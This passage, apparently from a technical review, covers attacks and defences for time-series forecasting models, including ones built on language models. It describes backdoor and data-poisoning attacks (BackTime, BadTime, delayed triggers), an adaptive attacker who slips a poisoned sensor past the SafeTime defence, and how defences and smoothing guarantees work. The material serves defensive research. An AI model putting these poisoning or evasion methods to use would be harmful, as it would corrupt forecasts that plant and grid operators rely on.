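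Twelve steps of five-minute traffic data cover only an hour. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly readings, which is long enough to affect maintenance planning. Its triggered forecasts were on average 57% closer to the chosen pattern than BackTime's, and the error on clean input changed by less than 1% on average. The attack still worked when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

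BadTime, however, assumes a much more powerful attacker. The victim sends its data and model design to an outside training service run by the attacker, who can change the data and the training procedure but not the network design. Someone who publishes a tampered checkpoint has similar control, but the models attacked in BadTime were forecasters each trained for one dataset.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to control when the false pattern appears. BackTime's pattern begins immediately after the trigger, at the same time on every affected variable, while the newer attack can delay it by a different amount for each variable. In the paper's example, an attacker acts at 6 p.m. to make the model falsely forecast congestion on one road at 7 p.m. and on another at 8:30 p.m. The attacker has full access to the training data but doesn't know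 which neural network the victim will train. Liu and colleagues report that their attack placed the false pattern more accurately than earlier attacks on five real datasets.

BackTime and the delayed attack were less impressive in an independent test by Obioma and colleagues, who ran both on five datasets and six networks. They counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's pattern than to what really happened.

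| Model and input | BackTime | Delayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, with trigger | 79.5% | 54.0% |
| Poisoned model, without trigger | 15.1% | 35.5% |
| Clean model, with trigger | 23.0% | 48.9% |

BackTime's trigger had far more effect on poisoned models than on clean ones, which shows that the poisoning planted a backdoor. Poisoning raised the delayed attack's success rate by only about five percentage points. Most of that attack's success came from chance or from the trigger disturbing the input directly, as an ordinary adversarial perturbation does.

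*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a fine-tuned foundation model. It used BackTime to poison the traffic data for forecasters built on three language models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. With the trigger present, the forecasts were within about 6 of the attacker's pattern, while the error on clean traffic was about 21. Extensive earlier training on text therefore did not protect the models from poisoned data later. Size may not explain why these models followed the pattern so closely, since one small network came within 3.2 of it.

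The harm from a false forecast depends on the decision it is used to make, so *Mind the Intention* (2026) links backdoors in power-network forecasts to disruption of the network's operation.

### Finding poison before training

Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen existing defences, most of them designed for classifiers, and found that none solved the problem. Many evaluate a whole training window at once, so if an attacker alters only a few sensors, the clean ones dominate and the window looks normal. Other defences try to detect examples that the model learns unusually fast or slowly, but poisoned and clean windows reached similar training errors within a few rounds. Further training on clean data helped somewhat, but requires data that someone has verified.

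The best of the thirteen also needed verified data. The version tested assumed that the defender knew the trigger's length, an assumption that Nguyen and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

Their own defence, TimeGuard, checks each sensor separately and needs no verified data. It starts training on a small set of stretches that look trustworthy and gradually adds more, up to half of the data. To help choose them, it checks how hard each stretch is to predict when the series runs backwards and how closely it resembles others. Poisoned stretches are harder to predict backwards because a backdoor links past to future, and they are unusually alike because they share a false pattern.

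On the traffic data, TimeGuard increased the distance between BackTime's triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, compared with 22.4 for the best existing defence. Error on clean traffic rose by under 3%, and training took 1.58 times as long. When the attacker adapted BackTime to hide both signs, the distance under TimeGuard fell to 30.6, still about twice the value without a defence.

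TimeGuard's results were much weaker on the electricity transformer data, the dataset closest to industrial equipment. It barely improved on the best existing defence against BackTime and raised the error on clean data by 14%.

A large distance from the attacker's pattern also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Against a crude random trigger, TimeGuard's distance on the traffic data was 104.7. A forecast that far from the attacker's pattern is probably far from the real traffic too, so the attack may have ruined the forecast even though it failed to produce that pattern.

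SafeTime, a defence by Obioma and colleagues, looks for the false continuation that follows a trigger instead of the trigger itself. An attacker can vary the trigger, but the model learns the false continuation only if similar ones repeatedly follow the trigger in the training data. SafeTime searches for movements in the sensor readings that recur more than the time of day can explain. It then stops using the affected sensors' readings as training targets and estimates their values from the other sensors.

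SafeTime found 99.8% of the sensors that BackTime and the delayed attack had altered (2,759 of 2,765). After retraining, BackTime's success rate fell from 79.5% to 13.8%, slightly below the rate without a trigger. With TimeGuard, it was 31.1%. SafeTime reduced the delayed attack's success rate from 54.0% to 32.0%, while the rate with TimeGuard was 55.1%.

SafeTime and TimeGuard add little computing time. SafeTime runs once per dataset, typically taking from 75 seconds to about 13 minutes on a single processor core. TimeGuard typically added 5 to 15 minutes on a graphics processor for every model trained.

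False flags can be a bigger problem than the computing required. On unaltered data, SafeTime flagged 16 of 1,177 sensors, but eight of those were among the 21 weather variables. In one attack on the weather data, it flagged all six altered variables and nine clean ones, leaving only six to estimate the other fifteen from. The error on clean input tripled, from 10.1 to 30.3. A small installation with few related sensors could have the same problem.

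Obioma and colleagues then gave the attacker the complete defence and let them test each version of the poison against it. SafeTime still flagged 351 of 352 altered sensors. On the electricity data, the attacker restored the 95 flagged sensors and kept the one SafeTime had missed. The backdoor on that sensor survived almost unchanged. One false forecast may do little harm in a power network with hundreds of meters, but it could be enough for an attacker at a plant where one pressure reading matters more than all the others.

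Neither defence has been tested much on industrial data. The tests used traffic, weather and electricity data, which follow regular daily patterns. A plant that repeats the same start-up sequence at irregular hours would produce recurring movements on many sensors at once, and SafeTime might wrongly flag these as poisoned data.

### When the poison is already in the weights

TimeGuard and SafeTime both work on training data that the operator holds. If a downloaded checkpoint already contains a backdoor, the operator has no poisoned data to clean.

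Further training can weaken such a backdoor. When Obioma and colleagues used clean data to retrain the last layer of models poisoned by BackTime, the attack's success rate fell from 79.5% to 55.2%. Xiang and colleagues found that only one of the defences they tried removed BadTime almost completely, and it required fine-tuning on half of the original training data. Foundation models are attractive because operators can use them zero-shot, but operators who do so miss this protection because they do no further training.

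Checking each input for a trigger does not work well either. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three methods for this, and the best scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three methods also made forecasting roughly 4 to 100 times slower.

### Could someone poison a foundation model's pretraining?

Pretraining could still be vulnerable even though no one has publicly demonstrated an attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites evidence that an attacker can poison a language model with surprisingly few documents, whatever the size of the model or dataset. If the same is true of time-series models, a modest number of altered series might be enough.

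Nobody appears to have tested whether the success of poisoning a time-series model depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. BackTime altered about 470 time steps, or 3%, of the training portion of one traffic dataset, on 107 sensors at once. An attacker could easily slip that many examples into a public archive. If the share matters, though, matching that 3% in a training set of 170 billion values would mean inserting about 5 billion, which would be much harder to do unnoticed.

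Some indirect evidence on poisoning comes from research on benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes its test data. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) continued training six released checkpoints of Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Lag-Llama on data in which they had planted harmless series. Moirai forecast the planted series no better than unseen ones even after 320 exposures to an exact copy, but the other models began to do so after 8 to 80, depending on the model.

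Ordinary pretraining repeats individual series much less. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of certain rainfall records appeared in about one unmixed training sample for Chronos, and that a whole 576-day window almost never appeared. A single altered series would therefore probably have little effect on the model. But a model can learn a backdoor without memorising any one series, because it only has to learn the link between trigger and response that many altered series share. The thresholds for exact copies therefore can't be used as thresholds for poisoning.

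### Tracing what a model learned from

If an archive turns out to have been poisoned two years ago, a plant would want to know whether its model was trained on that data. Yang and colleagues' work suggests that the plant could find this out far better from the developer's records than by testing the model.

Researchers searched the released Chronos training files for 300 windows of daily rainfall from American weather stations and found exact matches for 299. These matches prove that the data was in the files, but not that the model was trained on it. For TimesFM, Moirai and Lag-Llama, the researchers relied on published lists of datasets, which cannot show whether a particular series had been altered.

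Yang and colleagues could not tell by testing the model itself which rainfall records were in its training data. Four scores based on the model's error on a series came out between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Briefly training the model further and measuring how its weights moved did not separate the training records from the others either. All of these tests did pick up series that the team had planted many times, so they can detect heavy repetition but not the light exposure of normal pretraining.

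The reason is that training on the rainfall records had so little measurable effect on Chronos's forecasts. The model forecast the stations in its training data slightly worse than nearby stations outside it, because rainfall at the training stations was harder to predict. After adjusting for that difference, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from having seen the records was at most 5.2% of the model's training error, or 5.7% if nearby stations are treated as one group. The estimate is based only on rainfall data, in which about 73% of days are dry, and may not hold for pressure or vibration data.

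A backdoor would be even harder to trace this way. These tests compare how well a model handles series that the investigator already has, and a backdoored model handles ordinary series normally. The investigator would need the poisoned series, or at least the trigger, to know what to test.

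## What happens when sensors fail or operating conditions change?

A time-series foundation model usually tolerates noisy readings and gaps, but its forecasts can be badly wrong when a fault shifts the level or trend of the recent readings it receives. How the model should respond depends on whether the equipment itself has changed, which one sensor's readings cannot show.

### Four kinds of disturbance

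Noise is random scatter around the true value, such as electrical interference from a motor on a nearby vibration sensor. A sensor fault makes readings wrong in a more consistent way. For example, ice can block the narrow tube between a pipeline and its pressure transmitter, which then keeps sending 80 bar whatever the actual pressure. Data can go missing, for example when an offshore platform loses its radio link for an hour. A change of operating regime is a change in the process itself, as when a refinery switches to a heavier crude oil and has to run its pumps at a higher pressure.

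Noise, sensor faults and missing data do not change the process, so they should not change the forecast. When operating conditions change, the forecast should move with the readings. A model that keeps predicting the old pattern will therefore handle a drifting transmitter well but a switch to a new crude oil badly, while a model that follows the latest readings will do the opposite.

### The TS-Fault test

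*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) tested 21 forecasting models, ranging from a rule that repeats the last value to the foundation models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. Four of the six datasets came from electricity transformers, one recorded electricity consumption on 321 channels, and one recorded the weather. Each model forecast the next 96 readings from the previous 336, once with a clean history and once with a faulted version of it. Four fault types, five difficulty levels and six datasets gave 120 combinations, each tested on 20 pairs of clean and faulted histories. The foundation models ran zero-shot, while the researchers fitted or trained the other models on the data.

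The faults were deliberately placed in stretches of history that contained a change of pattern, lay near the peak or trough of a cycle, varied a lot, or strongly affected a reference model's forecast. The results therefore describe faults that occur at bad times, not at random ones.

The table shows how much each fault type raised the error. The third column gives the range across models of each model's median rise.

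| Fault type | Change to the history | Median rise in error | Cases with error at least 10 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A brief event on a single series, with its timing distorted | −1% to 18% | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | Linked series react to a shared event with the wrong timing, strength or direction | 0% to 3% | 0 |
| Regime change with missing data | Level, trend and cycle change, and readings drop out around the change | 9% to 87,000% | 537 |
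| Cascading failure | A faulty upstream sensor distorts downstream readings, some of which drop out | 8% to 10,200% | 347 |

Shocks to single series and broken correlations did little harm. Regime change with missing data did the most harm by far, raising the error at least tenfold in 86% of cases, compared with 56% for cascading failures.

The next table compares seven of the 21 models. The robustness ratio compares a model's error on faulted data with its error on clean data. The last column gives each model's rank among all 21 by median rise in error, where 1 is the most robust.

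| Model | Clean error | Faulted error | Robustness ratio | Rank by median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 18 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 | 17 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 10 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 | 21 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 4 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 | 7 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 2 |

These are mean squared errors, apparently on data scaled to a standard deviation of one. The square root of 162.7 is 12.8, so TimesFM's forecasts on faulted data missed by roughly 13 standard deviations. For the pressure sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, that would be 6.4 bar.

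Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rankings (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). N-BEATS was one exception, ranking first for accuracy and seventh for robustness. Among the foundation models, only TimesFM ranked near the top for accuracy. Chronos came eleventh and Moirai thirteenth, although Zhao and colleagues describe the foundation models as the most accurate and the most fragile.

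The three foundation models had the worst robustness ratios of all, though one dataset inflates them. TimesFM's average error rose from 0.516 to 162.7, a factor of 315, but its robustness ratio is 555 because that figure is the average of separate ratios for six datasets. Those ratios were between 148 and 334 on five datasets and 2,090 on electricity consumption. Without electricity consumption, the average ratio would be 248 for TimesFM, 231 for Chronos, 188 for Moirai and 147 for the next-worst model.

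### How much of this is fragility?

Much of the rise in error comes from how TS-Fault scores forecasts. Zhao and colleagues changed the history but left the future unchanged, so a model that follows its input scores badly. Even repeating the last value, which involves no learning, has a ratio of 106.

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show why foundation models follow their input so closely. Chronos-2 scales each window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, and undoes the scaling on its output. If every reading x becomes ax + b, with a positive, the network sees exactly the same scaled input, so the forecast f becomes

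f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b.

The researchers confirmed this on the released Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, apart from small rounding errors. Raising every reading by 5 bar raises the forecast by 5 bar. The forecast is as good as before if the real pressure has also risen by 5 bar, but it is off by an extra 5 bar if the transmitter is wrong.

TS-Fault alters the history a model receives but leaves the future values it must predict unchanged. If a model's errors average zero and its forecasts follow a shift of b standard deviations in the history, its mean squared error grows by b². A shift of 12.7 standard deviations would therefore be enough to raise TimesFM's error from 0.516 to 162.7, even if the model had no other weakness. This estimate is rough because TS-Fault alters only part of the window and changes its trend and cycle as well as its level.

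The LSTM is probably less affected because it calculates its forecast from internal values that always lie between −1 and 1, which limits its output however extreme the readings become. It also learned the usual level of each series in training, while a zero-shot model can infer that level only from the input window, which here is corrupted. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that recurrent networks smooth out a fault as they process the history. On either explanation, the LSTM would forecast poorly if the process really did move far outside its training data. If the researchers had shifted the future values along with the history, the ranking could well have reversed.

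That matters most for the regime-change test. The paper's example is a power grid entering emergency operation, but an emergency changes how the grid behaves. The test suits a drifting transmitter much better, because the process itself is unchanged and the forecast should not follow the readings.

The ratio also makes models that are accurate on clean data score worse. On electricity consumption, the published figures imply a clean-data error of about 0.10 for TimesFM and 2.0 for repeating the last value. Their errors on faulted data were 214 and 171. TimesFM's ratio was 24 times as high mainly because its error on clean data was about 20 times lower.

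Some extra fragility remains after these corrections. Averaged over all datasets, the foundation models' errors on faulted inputs were 18 to 28% larger than those from repeating the last value. The models may have extended a false trend into the future, whereas a repeated value stays flat. TS-Fault is good evidence that these models cannot recognise when their input history is false, but it does not measure how they handle a real change in operating conditions.

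### Noise, gaps and smaller faults

Ordinary noise does far less damage. *EIDOS*, which presents a rival foundation model, reports tests on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval. The scores below rate the whole predicted range. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means the model does as well as a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle.

| Input | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | EIDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
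| Noise of 0.2 standard deviations | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Noise of 0.8 standard deviations | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Large spikes on a fifth of the readings | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

At the highest noise level (equivalent to 0.4 bar on the pressure sensor), Chronos-2's error rose by 51% and EIDOS's by 32%. EIDOS's developers present the smaller increase as greater robustness, but EIDOS was less accurate without the noise, and Chronos-2 was still slightly more accurate at a noise level of 0.6. An operator with a noisy sensor would gain almost nothing by switching to EIDOS. An attacker can also choose changes that do more harm than random noise.

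Spikes hurt more, partly because the models divide their input by the window's standard deviation. Each spike was eight times the original standard deviation. When spikes affect a fifth of the readings, the window's standard deviation rises about 3.7-fold, so real fluctuations reach the network at roughly a quarter of their usual size.

Gaps do even less harm if the model knows where they are. *t0* (2026) describes a test on 12 forecasting tasks in which researchers marked up to 75% of the history as missing. Chronos-2's average error rose to 1.27 times normal when the missing readings were scattered and to 1.22 times when they formed continuous blocks, as in an outage. Scattered gaps did more harm, probably because they affect every patch, while blocks leave most patches complete. Some cases were much worse than the average. On a short series of COVID deaths, losing 75% of the readings at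 random points raised Chronos-2's error 4.4-fold.

This suggests that the false level and trend caused most of the harm in TS-Fault's regime-change test, and that the missing readings caused little. The comparison is imperfect because TS-Fault used an earlier version of Chronos and replaced missing readings with substitute values.

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary sensor faults. They applied eight faults separately, including a drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, a stuck sensor and a gap of up to half the window. Like Zhao and colleagues, they compared each forecast with the unaltered future values, but left out changes to the process itself. Their four datasets cover a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, road traffic and air quality in Beijing.

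Their ratios are far smaller than those in TS-Fault. On the wind-turbine data, the worst of the eight faults multiplied the error of a forecast that repeats the last value by only 1.32, compared with an average of 106 in TS-Fault. The size of the simulated fault matters a great deal, and neither study estimates how often faults of each size occur in real plants.

Of seven models, Chronos-2 had the largest worst-fault ratio on the transformer and traffic data and the second smallest on the other two datasets. The small ratios are weak evidence of robustness, because its clean forecasts on those two datasets were no better than repeating the last value.

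The study also tested the effect of scaling each window separately. Adding this step to networks that lacked it raised the average worst-fault ratio on all four datasets, by 0.05 to 0.27, and lowered average clean error on the transformer and traffic data. Because the study compared each network with and without the step, the results are good evidence that the scaling itself makes forecasts more sensitive to faults, including in Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which also use it.

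### When the process really changes

A foundation model's tendency to follow its input becomes an advantage when the process changes. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of cloud computing, points out that a zero-shot model has no parameters fitted to the old behaviour, so it needs no retraining when a machine's workload changes. Its alarm limits can still go out of date.

Bishi and colleagues tested real changes in conditions, where the values to be forecast changed along with the input history. They used three traffic datasets to compare the errors of Chronos-2 and TimesFM between weekdays and weekends, between peak and off-peak times, and between road sensors in different areas. In seven of the nine comparisons, the errors stayed the same or fell, partly because quiet roads are easier to forecast.

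The clearest failure was on weekends in San Diego, where Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%. Chronos-2's increase probably isn't due to chance, but TimesFM's could be. A simple historical average beat both models there, with an average error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2.

Almost all of Chronos-2's problem came from Saturdays, when its error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. This may be because the window held 512 readings, or just over five days, so a forecast made on Saturday morning started from a history with no weekend in it. By Sunday, the window included Saturday. The researchers tried shorter windows, which did not solve the problem, but they did not try longer ones. Chronos-2's full window of 8,192 readings would have covered 85 days. Forecasts for a plant that cleans a filter once a month could have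 the same problem if the window holds only a week.

The usual measure of how far two sets of readings differ gave no warning. Of San Diego's three changes, it was lowest for weekends and highest for off-peak traffic, so an engineer monitoring it would have investigated the off-peak change, even though errors there fell by about a third. The measure mostly reflects changes in level, which these models remove before forecasting.

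Switching models by day of the week did help. Bishi and colleagues used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, a choice they based on earlier data. A plant could similarly switch models during a planned start-up, but not for an unannounced change.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that a model's zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new data resembles its pretraining data. A model can therefore cope with a change from weekday to weekend traffic, which is common in its training data, and still fail on an unfamiliar industrial process.

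### Patterns the models miss

These models forecast some simple patterns poorly even when every reading is correct. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on artificial series such as straight lines, waves and exponential growth. The forecasts tended to move back towards the historical average, and they underestimated exponential growth.

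Accelerating growth is a warning sign in machinery. If a bearing's vibration doubles every day, a forecast that flattens out would lead a maintenance planner to think there is more time for repairs than there is. An anomaly detector might still work, because readings well above the forecast produce large residuals. The scaling step does not seem to make this weakness unavoidable, since further training Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several measures by more than 50%, although training it on all the patterns together brought only small gains.

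The models also made poor use of early warnings from other sensors. In one test, the researchers supplied a second series that revealed the target's future exactly. When the target was a random walk, which moves up or down unpredictably at each step, this should have made the forecast almost perfect, but Chronos-2's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a simple baseline.

A test on the Delaware River had a milder result. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges 100 miles apart, so upstream readings can help predict downstream ones. Adding them cut the error by 24% for DLinear, which was trained on the river data, but by only 6% for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 was more accurate without the upstream gauge, and with it the two models' errors were almost equal, at 6.74 for Chronos-2 and 6.69 for DLinear. Chronos-2 did benefit from linked sensors in the flight data that Lin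 and colleagues tested. Chronos-2 may be weaker when one sensor responds hours after another, which is common in pipelines and large process plants.

Models can also produce forecasts whose dynamics differ from those in the context window, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations in *Investigating Hallucinations of Time Series Foundation Models through Signal Subspace Analysis*. They link hallucinations to information about the window that fades as it passes through the network. Amplifying that information reduced hallucinations and improved forecasts.

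By this definition, a model that ignored the rewritten history in TS-Fault would be hallucinating, yet it would score well. Zou and colleagues treat the window as a guide to the future, while Zhao and colleagues treat the altered part of it as false. Each assumption suits some situations in a plant, but a forecaster cannot determine from the readings alone which one applies.

### Fault, regime change or attack?

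Suppose the pressure reading at a pump's outlet steps from 80 to 82 bar and stays there. The transmitter may have developed an offset, an operator may have partly closed a downstream valve, or an attacker may be adding 2 bar to the signal. If the readings are identical in all three cases, any model that receives only this sensor's data must produce the same forecast and the same residual.

The residual also fades, as TimesFM's did during long attacks in the water-plant data. The first jump of 2 bar triggers the alarm, but the alarm stops once readings of 82 bar fill the window. An operator who looks an hour later may see nothing unusual.

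Other instruments only partly narrow down the cause. The table adds a flow meter on the same network and a mechanical gauge that someone has to read at the pipe. Partly closing the valve raises the pressure and reduces the flow.

| Cause | Pressure reading | Flow reading | Gauge at the pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty transmitter | 82 bar | Unchanged | 80 bar |
| Valve partly closed | 82 bar | Lower | 82 bar |
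| Attacker falsifies pressure | 82 bar | Unchanged | 80 bar |
| Attacker falsifies pressure and flow | 82 bar | Lower | 80 bar |

If an attacker falsifies one of the two networked sensors, the readings look the same as those from a faulty transmitter, even to an operator who also checks the gauge. Falsifying both sensors makes the readings look like a valve change until someone reads the gauge. To tell a fault from an attack, the operator needs evidence from outside the process, such as network logs or a bench test of the transmitter.

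Real faults are often just as hard to recognise. Windmann and colleagues note that a sensor can stay biased, stick at its last value or fall out of sync with the others while its readings still look plausible. A forecaster may not reveal the disagreement between sensors either. In TS-Fault, broken correlations raised no model's median error by more than 3%. This stability is good for forecasting, but it makes a model unlikely to help detect a broken correlation.

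Researchers have mostly studied faults, regime changes and attacks separately. Apparently nobody has mixed similar-sized examples of all three and measured how often a detector or an engineer identifies the right cause.

A wrong diagnosis can cause harm because the right responses conflict. An engineer should ignore and replace a faulty transmitter, but ignoring an accurate one could hide a real rise in pressure. After a real change in operating conditions, the engineer should accept the new readings and recalculate the alarm limits. Doing the same during an attack would base the detector's limits on false readings, and retraining a model on those readings could poison it.

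## Which defences work against altered inputs, and what do they cost?

Adversarial fine-tuning is the defence with the best direct evidence for time-series foundation models. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes to the input. Against larger changes, a plant has to rely on measures outside the model that protect the readings or limit the harm from a wrong forecast.

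### Training on attacked examples

In each round of adversarial fine-tuning, the developer searches for the change δ that most increases the forecast error, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered input. The goal is the θ that minimises the average of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y),

where the maximum is over every δ that the perturbation budget allows, y is the true future and L is the penalty for a wrong forecast.

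Zhang and colleagues report that robustness improves substantially even when the attacked examples come from a different field than the data the model later forecasts. That could help a plant with few records of its own, since someone else could harden the model on public data first.

The search makes training slow. If it takes 10 gradient steps, each update of the weights needs about 11 passes through the model instead of one. A search as long as the 300-step attack in the study's main tests would need about 301. Developers therefore tend to train against a weaker attack than the one they should test with. Forecasting takes no more computation after this training than before.

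Defences can also reduce accuracy on clean data. *INTARG* (2026), which presents a new attack on forecasters, notes that earlier defences often trade robustness against accuracy and computing time. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports an exception in a small network that helps align the crystals that steer stray particles out of a particle accelerator's beam. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy under attack by 4.7 to 18.6%, depending on the size of the attack, and its accuracy on clean data by 0.4%. The study suggests that the attacked examples served as extra training data, which was scarce. A foundation model has already learned from billions of readings, so it may not gain accuracy in the same way.

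A hardened model may still fail against attacks unlike those in its training. For example, a classifier trained on large changes to the SWaT water-plant data failed on smaller ones.

When all the readings shift by the same amount, the forecasts of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 move too. Fine-tuning cannot prevent this either, because the sensitivity comes from the scaling step, not the weights.

### Repairing a single layer

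Model editing changes a few weights directly instead of retraining the model. Achar (2026) used it to repair TimesFM 2.5 in a master's project at San José State University, *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*.

Achar gave the model 1,024 readings of electricity consumption, divided them into four equal segments and attacked the segment the forecast was most sensitive to. Achar then used causal tracing to locate the layer where the altered readings began to corrupt the forecast. This technique generally involves restoring the clean internal values one layer at a time and checking which restoration repairs the output.

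The repair replaces one weight matrix W in that layer with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are columns of numbers. This changes how the layer responds to one pattern of internal values and has little effect on inputs that don't produce that pattern.

On four electricity channels, the edit reduced the mean squared error under attack by a factor of 96 to 860. The root mean squared error, which is in the original units, fell by a factor of about 10 to 29. Side effects on other inputs were small, with an error below 0.0015.

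These are large gains, but Achar calculated the edit to recover a known clean forecast from an attacked input, and a plant under attack would not have that forecast. The same edit repaired the damage from two other attacks at a range of budgets, which Achar takes as a sign that the repair is not specific to one attack. However, all three attacks follow the model's gradient, so they have much in common. A harder test would let the attacker calculate new changes on the edited weights.

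### Filters and ensembles

Filtering is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the readings. For example, a median filter replaces each reading with the median of the five readings centred on it, which eliminates an isolated spike. If spikes affect a random fifth of the readings, a group of five contains three or more spikes only about 6% of the time, so the filter removes most of them. Spikes this common roughly doubled Chronos-2's error score in one of the noise tests, so removing them would be useful.

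The filter is weakest at the end of the window. The two newest readings don't yet have two later neighbours, so the plant must either delay the forecast or treat those readings differently. Forecasts are also usually most sensitive to these readings.

An attacker can also avoid isolated spikes. Zhang and colleagues built their black-box attacks from changes to single readings, cosine waves, and wavelets, which are bursts lasting from a few readings to many. Wavelets did the most damage and cosine waves the least. A five-reading median filter would let the longer bursts through.

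More elaborate filters use a neural network to reconstruct what the signal should have been. *INTARG* describes one designed for classifying power-system events in real time. Such a filter might also smooth away the first signs of a real fault.

An ensemble runs several models and combines their forecasts. If two models forecast 80.1 and 79.8 bar and an attack pushes a third to 93.6, the median is 80.1. Attacks transfer poorly between foundation models, which supports using this defence. But if every model rescales its window, a uniform shift in the readings moves every forecast and therefore the median. Running three models also takes roughly three times as much computing as running one.

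A moving-target defence keeps several variants of a model and switches between them, so the attacker can't be sure which one to study. *MorphStrata* (2026) creates such variants for time series by perturbing individual layers. Apparently nobody has published a test of filters or ensembles on foundation-model forecasters against an attacker who knows about the defence.

### Averaging over noisy copies

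Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and combines the model's answers. It needs no retraining and works with any model.

The guarantee is easiest to understand for a classifier that labels a window of readings "normal" or "fault". The smoothed classifier labels noisy copies of the window and returns the most common label. A small change to the original readings can't change the label counts much, because the noisy copies made before and after the change cover nearly the same range of inputs.

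*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the standard formula. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the winning label:

radius = (σ/2)(z(pA) − z(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and pA and pB are the shares of the votes won by the top label and the runner-up. The function z is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

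A change of size r leaves the winner with a vote share of at least Φ(z(pA) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. For r = 0.64, this bound is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), or exactly half, the point at which the winner could lose its majority.

In practice, the vote shares are estimates. If "normal" wins 900 of 1,000 votes, we can be 99.9% sure only that its true share is at least about 0.87, which lowers the guaranteed radius to about 0.56.

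The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over 128 readings can alter each by 0.64/√128, or about 0.057. If the model standardises its readings, that is about 0.028 bar per reading on the pressure sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. An attacker who changes only one reading can alter it by 0.32 bar.

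These limits are well below the size of the attacks used against foundation models. At their lowest attack level, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change 32 or more readings by up to a quarter of the series' variance, which for standardised readings equals 0.25 standard deviations. Changing 32 readings by that amount gives a total size of 1.41, more than twice the guaranteed radius, and changing all 128 gives 2.83. Longer windows reduce the change the guarantee covers per reading. If the change is spread evenly over Chronos-2's full window of 8,192 readings, a radius of 0.64 covers only 0.007 standard deviations per reading.

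### What smoothing can guarantee for a forecast

Almost any change to the input moves a forecast slightly, so a guarantee must limit how far the forecast can move, rather than promise that the output stays the same as it could for a classifier's label.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, extended smoothing to forecasters that output a probability distribution for each future step. They measured changes in these distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to shift to turn one distribution into another. If an attack moves a whole distribution up by 0.3 bar without changing its shape, the distance is 0.3 bar. They call a forecaster robust at a given input if every change to that input below a set size moves each step's distribution by less than a set distance.

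Yoon and colleagues also considered how forecasts change as new readings arrive. If a model forecasts the pressure at 10:10, first at 10:00 and again at 10:01, one false reading at 10:01 should not completely change the forecast. They simulated a false reading by multiplying the newest reading by a chosen factor. In experiments on several real datasets, smoothing improved forecasts under attack and kept successive forecasts more consistent. They also added noise during training, because a model does better on noisy copies if it has learned from noisy data.

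*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) applied smoothing to models that use several linked series. It also proposed a form of adversarial training in which one part of the system learns to attack a few series while the forecaster learns to resist those attacks.

Guarantees are harder to obtain for continuous outputs than for labels. *FS-IQA* (2025), a study of models that score image quality, describes an earlier method that works only if the output stays within fixed bounds. An average has no useful guarantee without such bounds, because a few extreme outputs can change it greatly.

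Taking the median of the noisy copies' forecasts avoids this problem. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) does this for anomaly scores, and the same mathematics applies to any single forecast value. With σ = 0.5, an input change of size 0.64 cannot move the median outside the range between the original 10th and 90th percentiles. If those percentiles are 79.7 and 80.3 bar, the attacked forecast must stay between them.

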